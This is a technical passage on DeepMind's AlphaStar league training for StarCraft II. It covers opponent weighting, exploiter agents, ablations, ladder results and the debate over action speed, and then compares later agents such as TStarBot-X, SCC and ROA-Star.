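Training on the final result would discourage all three actions, while UPGO encourages the two good ones and discourages only the mistake. Handling a fight badly therefore does not make the agent unlearn the promising opening that came before it. This matters greatly for long plans, because an agent almost never executes them perfectly at first.

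UPGO is designed to count a lucky continuation in full but cut off an unlucky one, so it can overrate an action that leads to a gamble. That may be why DeepMind combined it with V-trace.

DeepMind also gave the value function the opponent's observations during training. An agent that sends its army across the map may find an empty base or a large hidden force. If the two are equally likely and the agent can't tell which it faces, a value function limited to the agent's own observations should predict 0, although the result will be close to +1 or −1. Most of the difference between result and prediction then reflects luck, so the agent would receive credit or blame for something it could not have known. With both sides' observations, the value function can predict +0.9 in one case and −0.9 in the other, and the remaining difference depends much more on how well the agent played.

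The agent gains no unfair advantage in a real match, because its policy never receives the hidden information and it plays without the value function. OpenAI Five could not have given its value function hidden information in this way, because its policy and value function shared an LSTM.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to beat the opponents it meets, so DeepMind had to choose those opponents. It first had an agent play all past versions of itself equally often, as in fictitious play. DeepMind found that this did not produce strong agents. Many games were wasted because the agent already beat most old versions almost every time.

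Prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, picks opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If A is the learning agent and x_B is its chance of beating a frozen player B, it meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. DeepMind used two versions of the weighting function f. The default was (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. The alternative was x(1 − x), which favours opponents close to the agent's own level.

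Suppose that an agent beats B in 90% of games, C in 50% and D in 20%. With p = 2, the value in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source library that reproduces the league's matchmaking, the first weighting gives B a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, C 0.5² = 0.25 and D 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each by the total of 0.90 gives the share of games:

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Uniform choice | Weighting (1 − x)² | Weighting x(1 − x) |
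|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| C | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Choosing opponents uniformly trains an agent to maximise its average win rate, so it can do well while ignoring a rare opponent that always beats it. Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, makes such an opponent much harder to ignore. Suppose an agent faces a league of 100 players, beats 99 of them 90% of the time and always loses to the last one. Under uniform choice, it meets that last player in 1% of its games. Under (1 − x)², the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99 and the last player has a weight of 1, so the agent meets that player in about half its games.

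Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximising the agent's worst result against anyone in the league, rather than its average result. If the league contained every possible strategy, an agent that fully achieved this would have an equilibrium strategy. A real league contains only the strategies its members find, so the agent's quality depends on how well they search.

Concentrating on the hardest opponents can also slow learning, because (1 − x)² gives the most weight to opponents that always win, and an agent learns little from them. The weighting x(1 − x) gives no weight to opponents that always win or always lose, and the most weight to evenly matched ones. In the example, the agent would win about 48% of its games under x(1 − x), compared with 29% under (1 − x)². DeepMind therefore used x(1 − x) for main exploiters, which start much weaker than their targets, and for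 main agents that were struggling.

OpenAI's scores for past opponents had a similar purpose, but each score fell only when the current agent beat that opponent, so the scores lagged behind the agent's win rates. DeepMind's coordinator, a central program, estimated every learning agent's win rate against every player in the league and used those estimates directly. Extra machines played games just to keep the estimates up to date.

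### The three roles

PFSP can only choose among existing opponents, and agents that all try to beat everyone may neglect the same strategies. DeepMind compares its solution to practising StarCraft with friends, where a good training partner exposes a person's flaws but does not have to be able to beat everyone. The league therefore had main agents, which tried to beat everyone, and two kinds of exploiter, which looked for weaknesses. From time to time, the league froze a copy of each learning agent and added it as a permanent opponent, or "player". The league's design builds on policy-space response oracles, an earlier scheme that grows a population by repeatedly training best responses to it.

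| Role | Number | Opponents | When the league freezes a copy | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, by PFSP; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past copies | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | Always |
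| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, by PFSP | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | 25% chance |

#### Main agents

The league had one main agent for each race, and these three later played people on the ladder. The main agents normally spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play, compared with 80% for OpenAI Five. DeepMind kept some ordinary self-play because agents learn quickly from it. In these games, each main agent faced the current main agents of all three races, so the Protoss agent also practised against the latest Terran and Zerg agents.

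The remaining 15% of their games were used to check whether a main agent had forgotten how to beat an older main agent or still lost to a past main exploiter. DI-engine's code looks first for exploiters that still beat the agent, then for older main agents it can no longer beat, and uses PFSP to choose among those it finds. If it finds neither, the game becomes ordinary self-play, as in DeepMind's design. A main agent with neither problem would therefore spend half of its games on self-play.

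#### Main exploiters

A main exploiter played only against the main agents and their past copies, so it did not need to be good against other opponents. Even a strategy that would fail against any opponent watching for it was useful if it beat the current main agents, because they would then face it in training and learn to counter it.

The exploiter began as a copy of the imitation agent, and at first the main agents would beat it nearly every time. DeepMind therefore let it start against older, weaker copies of the main agents, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting. Vinyals and colleagues write that exploiters did this half of the time "and if" their chance of winning was below 20%, so it is unclear whether both conditions had to hold. DI-engine checks only the win rate and matches the exploiter with an older copy whenever the current main agent is too strong.

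Once the league had frozen a copy of the exploiter, the exploiter restarted from the imitation agent. This gave it a chance to find a different attack, whereas further training would probably have refined the same one.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals gave an example of what this pressure may have taught AlphaStar. StarCraft players often wall off the entrance to their base with buildings, and AlphaStar had learned to leave no gaps. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning in general but "especially" the exploiters, since one of them would probably have slipped through any hole. This is a developer's explanation, not a test result, but it is plausible because a gap does no harm in most games, and an agent has little reason to close gaps until it plays an opponent that looks for them.

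#### League exploiters

League exploiters played against all past players, including other exploiters, and looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. Main exploiters never trained against league exploiters, so a league exploiter could rely on a strategy with obvious weaknesses. After the league froze a copy of it, a league exploiter started again only a quarter of the time and otherwise kept its parameters, so it had longer than a main exploiter to develop a difficult strategy.

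Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles among the frozen players, meaning trios in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There were also roughly 40 times as many possible trios with an exploiter as without one, if about 30% of the frozen players were main agents, but a trio with an exploiter was still several hundred times as likely to form a cycle. Exploiters were specialists that beat some players and lost to others, whereas newer main agents usually beat older ones.

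#### How often the exploiters succeeded

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so the 2 × 10⁹ steps in the freezing rules took about 11 hours and the 4 × 10⁹ steps about 22. The 11-hour figure agrees with DeepMind's record of one main agent, whose 40th copy joined the league on day 20, an average of one copy every 12 hours.

At that pace, 44 days of training would produce about 260 copies of main agents. If every exploiter had trained until its time limit, the exploiters would have added about 660 more, for a total of roughly 920. DeepMind reports almost 900. Exploiters that reached the 70% target early would have pushed the number higher, so most of them probably joined the league because they hit the time limit. This is unsurprising for league exploiters, since beating every one of several hundred players 70% of the time is extremely hard. Exploiters that missed the target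 could still be useful. Under PFSP, a main agent would play an exploiter that beat it in 40% of games much more often than an old version it always defeated.

The league's search for weaknesses was also limited, because every main exploiter started from human play, was penalised for moving away from it, and was reset after about a day. These limits suited DeepMind's aim of preparing AlphaStar for human opponents, who mostly play like other humans. But they made the league less likely to find a strategy that no person would use, or one that takes weeks of training to learn.

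### The size of the league

Each of the 12 learning agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks, for 44 days. Half of the chips computed the agent's actions in 16,000 simultaneous matches, and the other half updated its parameters. Han and colleagues put the league's total at 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores and 192,000 simultaneous matches.

Only three of the 12 agents were candidates for the final test, so three quarters of this hardware trained exploiters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2024, also notes how much the extra roles add to the resources needed for training. Training so many exploiters was therefore a large bet that a main agent learns more from a few hundred opponents with different aims than from more practice against versions of itself. OpenAI Five's pool may have held about 22,000 past versions,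 but they all came from a single agent with the same aim throughout.

DeepMind also differed from OpenAI in how it reused data, with AlphaStar's learners using each sample twice. In OpenAI's experiments, using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. V-trace may have made reuse less harmful for AlphaStar, or DeepMind may have accepted slower learning per update to save on machines that run the game. Vinyals and colleagues report no experiments that varied the amount of reuse, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

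Each agent generated about 25,000 new steps per second, and each step was used twice in training. If a step lasted 370 milliseconds on average, as it did in the finished agent, that is roughly 1,100 years of play for each learning agent and 13,000 years for the whole league. At ten minutes a match, the human replays come to about 18 years. Training on them was enough to take AlphaStar past 84% of players, and the league used several hundred times as much experience to take it past most of the rest.

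## AlphaStar's results and what its ablations showed

A smaller, earlier league produced the first AlphaStar agents to face professionals. It ran for 14 days, compared with the later league's 44, and its agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. DeepMind tested the agents privately in December 2018 and showed the matches in January 2019.

### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December, AlphaStar won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally played Zerg. Synced (2019) reports that he had prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss and rated his own level with that race below professional standard. A week later, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score.

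DeepMind calculated an equilibrium mixture of the league's players and drew a different agent from it for every game against either man. If MaNa discovered a weakness in one agent, the next might not have had it.

When DeepMind presented the matches on 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game live and beat a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes how MaNa harassed the agent and exploited its obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. DeepMind had estimated internally that camera agents were above 7,000 MMR, well ahead of both professionals.

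Korzekwa considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have trained for too little time, or the earlier agents may have had similar flaws that MaNa needed a few games to find. He favours the first two. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and agents at that stage of the original league lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The third is hard to rule out because MaNa never played the earlier agents again.

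### The dispute over speed and vision

DeepMind at first attributed the ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or a wider view. As evidence, it cited AlphaStar's average of 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, it added that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

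Those bursts matter because a few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft match. Korzekwa compared each player's fastest five seconds in the second game against MaNa. MaNa reached 615 APM and AlphaStar 495, but MaNa was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was directing a battle.

Korzekwa also examined 15 replays of professional matches. In combat, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it never misclicked. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, so his figures are rough, but the gap is large. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thinks the question is harder to settle than many critics assumed.

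DeepMind had capped the agents' actions in December, but the cap allowed 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, which hardly restricts an agent that wastes no clicks.

The agents also saw everything their units could see across the whole map at once, so they used no actions to look around and could easily direct fights in several places. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. This is a weak defence, because the agent needed no actions to switch. In a later comparison of agents that had only learned by imitation, those that didn't have to move a camera beat the game's elite bot 96% of the time, and those that did beat it 87% of the time.

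### What DeepMind changed

The later version of AlphaStar, trained in the 44-day league, used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind explains that one such action can include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game's own counter may count it as three actions. Moving the camera also counts as one of the 22.

These limits brought AlphaStar's speed close to that of its human opponents. Vinyals and colleagues compare effective actions per minute, which the game counts without redundant clicks. The Terran agent averaged 183 and people averaged 174, but the agent's peak was lower, at 571 compared with 873.

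AlphaStar could still target places outside the camera more accurately than people can, and select its own units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to exploit these advantages, because it had learned its habits from people.

TLO, who helped to set the limits, said the agent felt "very fair" and no longer caught everything when he did several things at once. He is also an author of the paper, so he was not an independent judge. MaNa, who was not an author, thought the new limits made for compelling games, though he could still spot some of the agent's weaknesses.

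### Ratings on the public ladder

In July 2019, Blizzard began letting players on its European ladder opt in to games against AlphaStar, without telling them when they would meet it. DeepMind tested an agent for each race after imitation, after 27 days in the league and after 44 days. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents. The final agents played 30 games each:

| Agent | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
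|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

DeepMind summarised these results as Grandmaster level for all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 people were still rated above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. In the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, DeepMind said about 50 to 100 people still outperformed AlphaStar, a range that fits only the Protoss agent.

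To check its rating method, DeepMind applied it to the latest 200 games of TLO, one of the better players, and got 6,334. Blizzard's own figure was 6,336. By Blizzard's formula, the Protoss agent would beat a player with that rating about 46% of the time. TLO's 5–0 loss in December, when he played his weaker race against agents with looser limits, is therefore weak evidence of the final agent's strength.

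By the same formula, thirty games also leave a standard error of about 130 points, even against evenly matched opponents, so the ranking of the three agents could partly be luck. Their general level is much less uncertain, since all three won most of their games against strong opponents.

AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps, which was not special treatment because human players also need to accept only four. DeepMind once ran the single-map agents from the first league on every ladder map by mistake, which provides a little evidence about unfamiliar maps. The agents played decently, though less well than on their own map.

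### Strange mistakes and repeated play

Players soon learned to recognise AlphaStar, and DeepMind stopped the 27-day test early because the agents were no longer anonymous. According to Korzekwa, one clue was that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts people use to select their units. It also blocked its own base with buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with failing plans.

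Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of Britain's top players, told the BBC about a game in which AlphaStar did not adapt to an opponent's all-aircraft army and lost. Sekha found this interesting because such odd strategies are more common among weaker players.

A forum post, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), argues that AlphaStar lacked a decent answer to any strategy that had not emerged in its league. In its main example, a Terran agent trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, but the agent destroyed one and started rebuilding it before the units could get out. The post attributes such mistakes to a lack of causal reasoning, the ability to work out how an opponent would respond to a move.

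Commenters under the same post traced the factory game to the 27-day agent. One of them also disputed the explanation for AlphaStar's mistakes, arguing that it may have needed a larger network. The commenter pointed out that the network in DeepMind's Go programs plays at a professional level without any search, even in positions it never saw in training. The mistakes fit both explanations.

The post also claims that the league's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, so the Protoss and Terran agents never practised against a strong late-game Zerg and did worse against human Zerg players. The ladder results give this little support. The Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg. The Terran agent won 10 of 15, a better rate than against the other races, although its rating against Zerg, which accounts for opponents' strength, was slightly lower.

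AlphaStar appeared in public again on 1 and 2 November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reports that visitors could play against it there. According to the comments under the forum post, the 2018 world champion, Serral, lost four of his five games, three to the Protoss agent and one to the Zerg agent. He beat the Terran agent because it kept building the same units even after his late-game army had repeatedly destroyed them.

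Serral had no time to warm up and did not use his own equipment. Another player at the event won seven games out of ten under the same conditions, and one commenter thought he had largely figured out how AlphaStar played by the end. The ladder test was designed to avoid this kind of repeated play. The seven wins are only weak evidence, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time.

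David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to reach the level of the very best players.

### What the league added

An ablation removes or changes part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. DeepMind could not practically repeat the whole league for every question, so it ran its ablations in a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10^10 training steps. In the full league, each agent processed about 19 times as many steps.

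Vinyals and colleagues rated each version over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. These were 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. On this scale, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's elite bot scores 603. These ratings are not comparable to MMR.

With main agents alone, the rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues give two formulas for converting ratings into win rates, and the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning 67% of games under one and 76% under the other.

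The exploiters were evidently useful, but the experiment may exaggerate their value for two reasons. If every agent trained for the same number of steps, the larger leagues also used more compute. Over a third of the test opponents were also league exploiters, so a main agent that had trained against league exploiters had already practised against that type of opponent.

DeepMind also measured each league's performance as a whole, assuming it could choose the best mixture of its players. The score was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. A larger jump is natural here, because exploiters give a league more strategies to choose from.

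Over the full league's 44 days of training, main exploiters became less successful, and main agents beat a growing share of 17 agents that used hand-picked strategies and that they had never met in training. The main agents therefore generalised to new opponents, though only to ones that followed human plans and had learned in much the same way.

### Choosing opponents and forgetting

The next comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, DeepMind found each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over the course of training:

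| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the mixture. The mixture's 21-point lead means winning 51% or 52% of games, which could easily be noise. But the self-play agent won fewer than half its games against its toughest past version, while the mixture won 71%. Playing half the games against past versions therefore reduced forgetting without weakening the agent.

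Training only against past versions also prevented forgetting but produced much weaker agents. Playing the latest version made the agents improve quickly. OpenAI published no such comparison for its 80/20 split.

It is unclear how forgetting develops over a longer run. At the full league's rate of freezing main agents, 10^10 steps would produce only five past versions.

### Human data and action limits

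Human games made the largest difference of all. Each row after the second adds one more use of them:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was much worse than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Starting from imitation fixed most of this weakness, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Reinforcement learning became far more effective once a penalty kept the agent close to human play, so the agent needed human games throughout training.

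The score of 149 shows how slowly an agent learns at first when it starts from scratch and is rewarded only for winning, but it isn't the highest score such an agent could reach. The run was short, and an early DeepMind agent had beaten the built-in bots through self-play alone. In 2019, Silver told the BBC that learning StarCraft II entirely without human data was still an open research question.

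DeepMind also trained agents with different action limits. Halving the usual limit barely changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but the rating fell to 1,419 at a quarter of the limit and to 1,145 at a tenth. Surprisingly, looser limits also lowered the rating, to 1,411 with double the usual limit and 1,392 with no limit.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions spend their training perfecting unit control instead of exploring different strategies. TLO described a similar pattern in Rock Paper Shotgun. He said that before the restrictions, AlphaStar often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more diverse soon after DeepMind introduced them. Another possible explanation is that DeepMind had tuned its other settings for the usual limit. Either way, the result at half the limit makes it unlikely that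 the later agent's strength depended on the exact number of actions allowed.

### The learning method and the network

DeepMind tested the learning method by itself by training agents against a fixed mixture of ten early league exploiters. The agent won 49% of its games with V-trace alone. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Hiding the opponent's observations from the value function reduced the win rate from 82% to 22%. Much of AlphaStar's success therefore came from parts that would work just as well without a league.

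The network's design also affected how well it played. DeepMind trained networks by imitation only and tested them against the elite bot. The simplest version won none of its games. Letting the network choose its own delays raised the win rate to 7%. Adding the pointer network then raised it to 36%, the transformer to 71% and the scatter connections to 87%. These figures depend on the order in which DeepMind added the parts, so they don't measure what each would contribute alone.

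### Cycles among the agents

The counts of about 3,000,000 cycles with an exploiter and 200 among main agents alone come from the league's payoff matrix, a table of how often each player beat every other. If roughly 260 of the 900 players were main agents, about one in 40 possible trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 15,000 trios of main agents. Both counts leave out weaker cycles because of the 70% threshold.

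Balduzzi and colleagues, whose 2019 paper explained why plain self-play depends on transitivity, also showed how to separate a payoff matrix into an order of strength and a set of cycles. Count a certain win as +1 and a certain loss as −1, so a 70% win rate is +0.4 and a 90% win rate is +0.8. Suppose that three exploiters form a cycle, each beating the next 70% of the time, and that a main agent beats all three 90% of the time:

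| | Exploiter 1 | Exploiter 2 | Exploiter 3 | Main agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter 1 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Exploiter 2 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Exploiter 3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Main agent | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |

Each player's average works like a rating. The main agent's average is 0.8 higher than each exploiter's, which matches its actual result against each of them. The averages predict an even game between two exploiters, but the actual result is +0.4 or −0.4, and this difference is the cyclic part. An agent gets stronger overall by raising its average, because merely moving around the cycle gains against one opponent and loses against another.

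Czarnecki and colleagues then studied how much of a game is cyclic at each level of skill. They found an equilibrium mixture of all the players, put the players in that mixture in the top layer, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. In the example, the main agent forms the top layer and the three exploiters form the next. In the nine games they studied, the middle layers were the largest, which is why they compare the games to a spinning top.

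They also proved that an agent that beats every member of a layer must belong to a higher one. A layer's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every player in that layer or below, so none of those players can beat all the layer's members. Beating only some of them is much weaker evidence, since exploiter 3 beats exploiter 1 but is no stronger overall. This is a good argument for making main agents play everyone in the league, and for giving the most games to the opponents that still beat them.

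However, the proof does not extend to the real league, because it requires the agent to face every strategy in a layer. StarCraft's middle layers may contain astronomically many strategies, and the league had about 900 players. Newer main agents also beat older ones partly because DeepMind trained each one to beat its predecessors. The matrix does not include strong strategies that the league never found.

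If the top of the game really is narrow, a good agent might need far less variety in its opponents than AlphaStar had, and some later agents for other games reached a high level without a league. But a narrow top would not protect a particular agent from every specialist. Researchers later trained adversaries against superhuman Go programs and found that a player can beat nearly everyone and still lose to an otherwise weak opponent.

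## Later agents for StarCraft and similar games

Since 2019, several companies have trained StarCraft II agents with AlphaStar's basic method, imitation learning followed by league training, on far smaller budgets. The best agents could compete with professionals, but each with only one race. The teams that published details had to change how the exploiters worked. Tencent also applied OpenAI Five's approach to a similar team game, with more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI Five used.

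### AlphaStar's method on a smaller budget

Tencent's TStarBot-X, which Han and colleagues described in 2020, plays Zerg against Zerg. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, present StarCraft Commander, an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai that trained in a league of Terran against Terran. Tencent returned to the game in 2023 with ROA-Star, which Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, tested in games of Protoss against Protoss. The table shows how much play one main agent had to learn from:

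| System | Race in games against people | Matches running at once | Steps processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | All three | 16,000 | 50,000 |
| ROA-Star | Protoss | 2,400 | 11,000 |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 2,240 | 6,720 |
| SCC | Terran | 1,000 | 800 |

TStarBot-X trained for 57 days and SCC for 58, which was not enough extra time to make up for their slower speed compared with AlphaStar. Each SCC agent played the equivalent of about 30 years of StarCraft. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 200 years for each AlphaStar agent, but it would be about 1,100 years at the speed of AlphaStar's later league.

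TStarBot-X and SCC needed fewer resources than AlphaStar partly because their task was smaller. Each trained in its league on a single match-up and a single map, while AlphaStar's main agents had to learn every match-up between the three races on four maps. TStarBot-X and SCC also did not have to move a camera.

TStarBot-X also used each piece of data about five times, compared with twice for AlphaStar. In OpenAI's small Dota 2 experiments, an agent that reused its data 6.3 times stalled below the level of a hand-written bot, whereas TStarBot-X kept improving for eight weeks. The two cases are hard to compare because TStarBot-X started from imitation and used a different update rule. Still, its progress shows that heavy reuse doesn't always ruin training.

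### Exploiters that could not keep up

Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league on a small scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in each of several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. The whole league produced very few types of unit.

Tencent's team blames a lack of exploration, and the exploiters were a large part of the problem. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter restarted from the imitation agent after at most about a day and then had to catch up with a main agent that never restarted. At Tencent's speed, the same number of training steps would have taken more than ten days. With fewer steps, the exploiters stayed too weak to threaten the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

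All three teams gave their exploiters a head start, a definite plan to follow, or both:

- **TStarBot-X** trained six extra imitation agents, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these. It also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games.
- **SCC** started new exploiters as copies of the current main agent. It then rewarded them for following a specific human plan, often one that already did well against the main agent.
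- **ROA-Star** added two kinds of exploiter. One kind starts from the main agent and perfects a plan that the main agent already wins with. The other starts from the imitation agent and practises a plan that the main agent carries out badly.

Wang and colleagues give the reaper rush as an example of why this helps. In this attack, common among human players, a Terran player sends fast, cliff-jumping soldiers into the enemy base within the first few minutes. The rush works only if it is executed well, and exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely learned to do that, so the main agent had little reason to prepare for it. Once SCC rewarded exploiters for following the plan, the main agent faced a strong version in training and learned to handle it, even against people.

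Some of the apparent robustness of AlphaStar's main agents was probably due to exploiters that searched poorly for weaknesses. DeepMind's main exploiters became less successful over the 44 days of training, which could mean that the main agents had few weaknesses left. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own version of AlphaStar's league, but their new exploiters were better at finding weaknesses.

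Tencent's smaller league also needed hand-written rules. Han and colleagues wrote six for the main agent, such as building a counter to aircraft after seeing an enemy air unit, and penalised the agent for breaking them. They argue that people learn such facts by reading the instructions, whereas an agent might need an enormous number of games. For the last 15 days, they also penalised the main agent if its play in the first four minutes of a game differed too much from that of its version from about 12 hours earlier. The agent improved noticeably faster after that. In separate week-long runs, the league with all these additions clearly beat the small copy of AlphaStar's league, but a week is too short to show how the copy would have done after two months.

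### Learning to scout

Another weakness of AlphaStar, according to Huang and colleagues, was that it seldom scouted effectively in the games that DeepMind released. In those games, Grandmaster players beat it easily with unusual attacks such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers near the enemy's base early in the game.

ROA-Star has an additional network that predicts what the opponent is hiding, including its units, research and important buildings. The true answers are available during training, so the team could reward the agent for scouting that improved the predictions. For a single item, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct answer. If p is 50%, the error is 0.69. If a scout finds a revealing building and p rises to 80%, the error drops to 0.22, and the agent earns a reward of 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. The agent is not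 penalised if the error rises, because the opponent's plans become harder to predict as the game goes on.

This reward is more direct than AlphaStar's training signal, which rewarded scouting only if it eventually helped to win the game. It also requires people to decide in advance that scouting matters, much as OpenAI's shaped reward required them to decide that gold and towers matter.

### How many human games are enough

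AlphaStar learned to imitate human players from 971,000 replays. TStarBot-X used 309,571 and SCC used 105,034. SCC's experiments suggest that even fewer would have been enough for a decent start.

Wang and colleagues trained the same network on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays. All three versions peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the game's elite bot, though the version trained on the fewest replays soon got worse, probably because it had begun to memorise them. Using replays from better players helped more than adding replays, and with 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 MMR, the peak was about 85%. The full set of replays became useful only with larger batches. The final version trained on all the replays in large batches, then on 3,458 games won by players rated above 5,500, and beat the elite bot 97% of the time.

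Han and colleagues raised their imitation agent's win rate against the same bot from 68% to 85% by giving more weight to rare actions in the replays and less to waiting and the generic right-click command.

These tests were against a bot, and Wang and colleagues did not run a separate league starting from each imitation agent. A league also takes its human plans from replays, so a few thousand games might contain too few plans even if they are enough for an agent to learn the basics. Still, a team can probably use AlphaStar's method in a game with far fewer than a million recorded matches.

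### Results against people

| Agent | Opponents | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Two Master players, not using their usual race | 24–0 |
| TStarBot-X | Two Grandmaster players | 11–1 |
| SCC, during training | One Diamond, one Master and two Grandmaster players | 17–3 |
| SCC, final version | The professionals TIME and TooDming | 4–0 |
| ROA-Star | Amateurs | 20–0 |
| ROA-Star | herO | 3–2 |
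| ROA-Star | Cyan | 12–8 |
| ROA-Star | Jieshi | 10–10 |
| ROA-Star | MacSed | 10–10 |

SCC's 4–0 is the best score against professionals, but an agent evenly matched with its opponents would win 4–0 one time in 16. SCC also picked one of its three main agents at random for its test games, which would have made it harder for opponents to work out a counter. In the first match against TIME, it built large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can also land and fight on the ground. People rarely build so many, and some players began to copy the strategy.

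ROA-Star's results are more informative because three of the professionals played 20 games each, which gave them some time to learn the agent's habits. N0tail thought this kind of repeated play would let OG beat OpenAI Five. None of the three won more than half of their games against ROA-Star.

ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, or 54%, with a standard error of about six points. One opponent, herO, ranked second among professional Protoss players, and the others ranked between 19th and 39th. The agent was about as good as these players, so Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it superhuman. It is still a considerable achievement with less than a quarter of AlphaStar's processing speed per agent.

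The record of DI-star, from the Chinese company SenseTime, is harder to judge. SenseTime (2022) announced that the agent had played 100 million games in five weeks and become as good as top professionals, but published no match scores with the claim. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab* lists the project's released agents, all for Zerg against Zerg. It rates the imitation agent at Diamond level and those trained by reinforcement learning at Master or Grandmaster. The agents are useful mainly because anyone can download them and look for weaknesses.

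None of this work fully repeats DeepMind's anonymous test of all three races on Blizzard's public ladder. The TStarBot-X and SCC teams had no access to the ladder, so they tested their agents against invited players.

### Other races and an unfamiliar map

SCC provides some evidence that skill from a narrow league carries over. Wang and colleagues tested it against the strongest cheating bot, which sees the whole map and gathers resources faster than a player can. They used all three opposing races and a map called Catalyst, which appeared in neither the human replays nor the league:

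| Opponent's race on Catalyst | After imitation | After the league |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 19% | 99% |
| Protoss | 8% | 100% |
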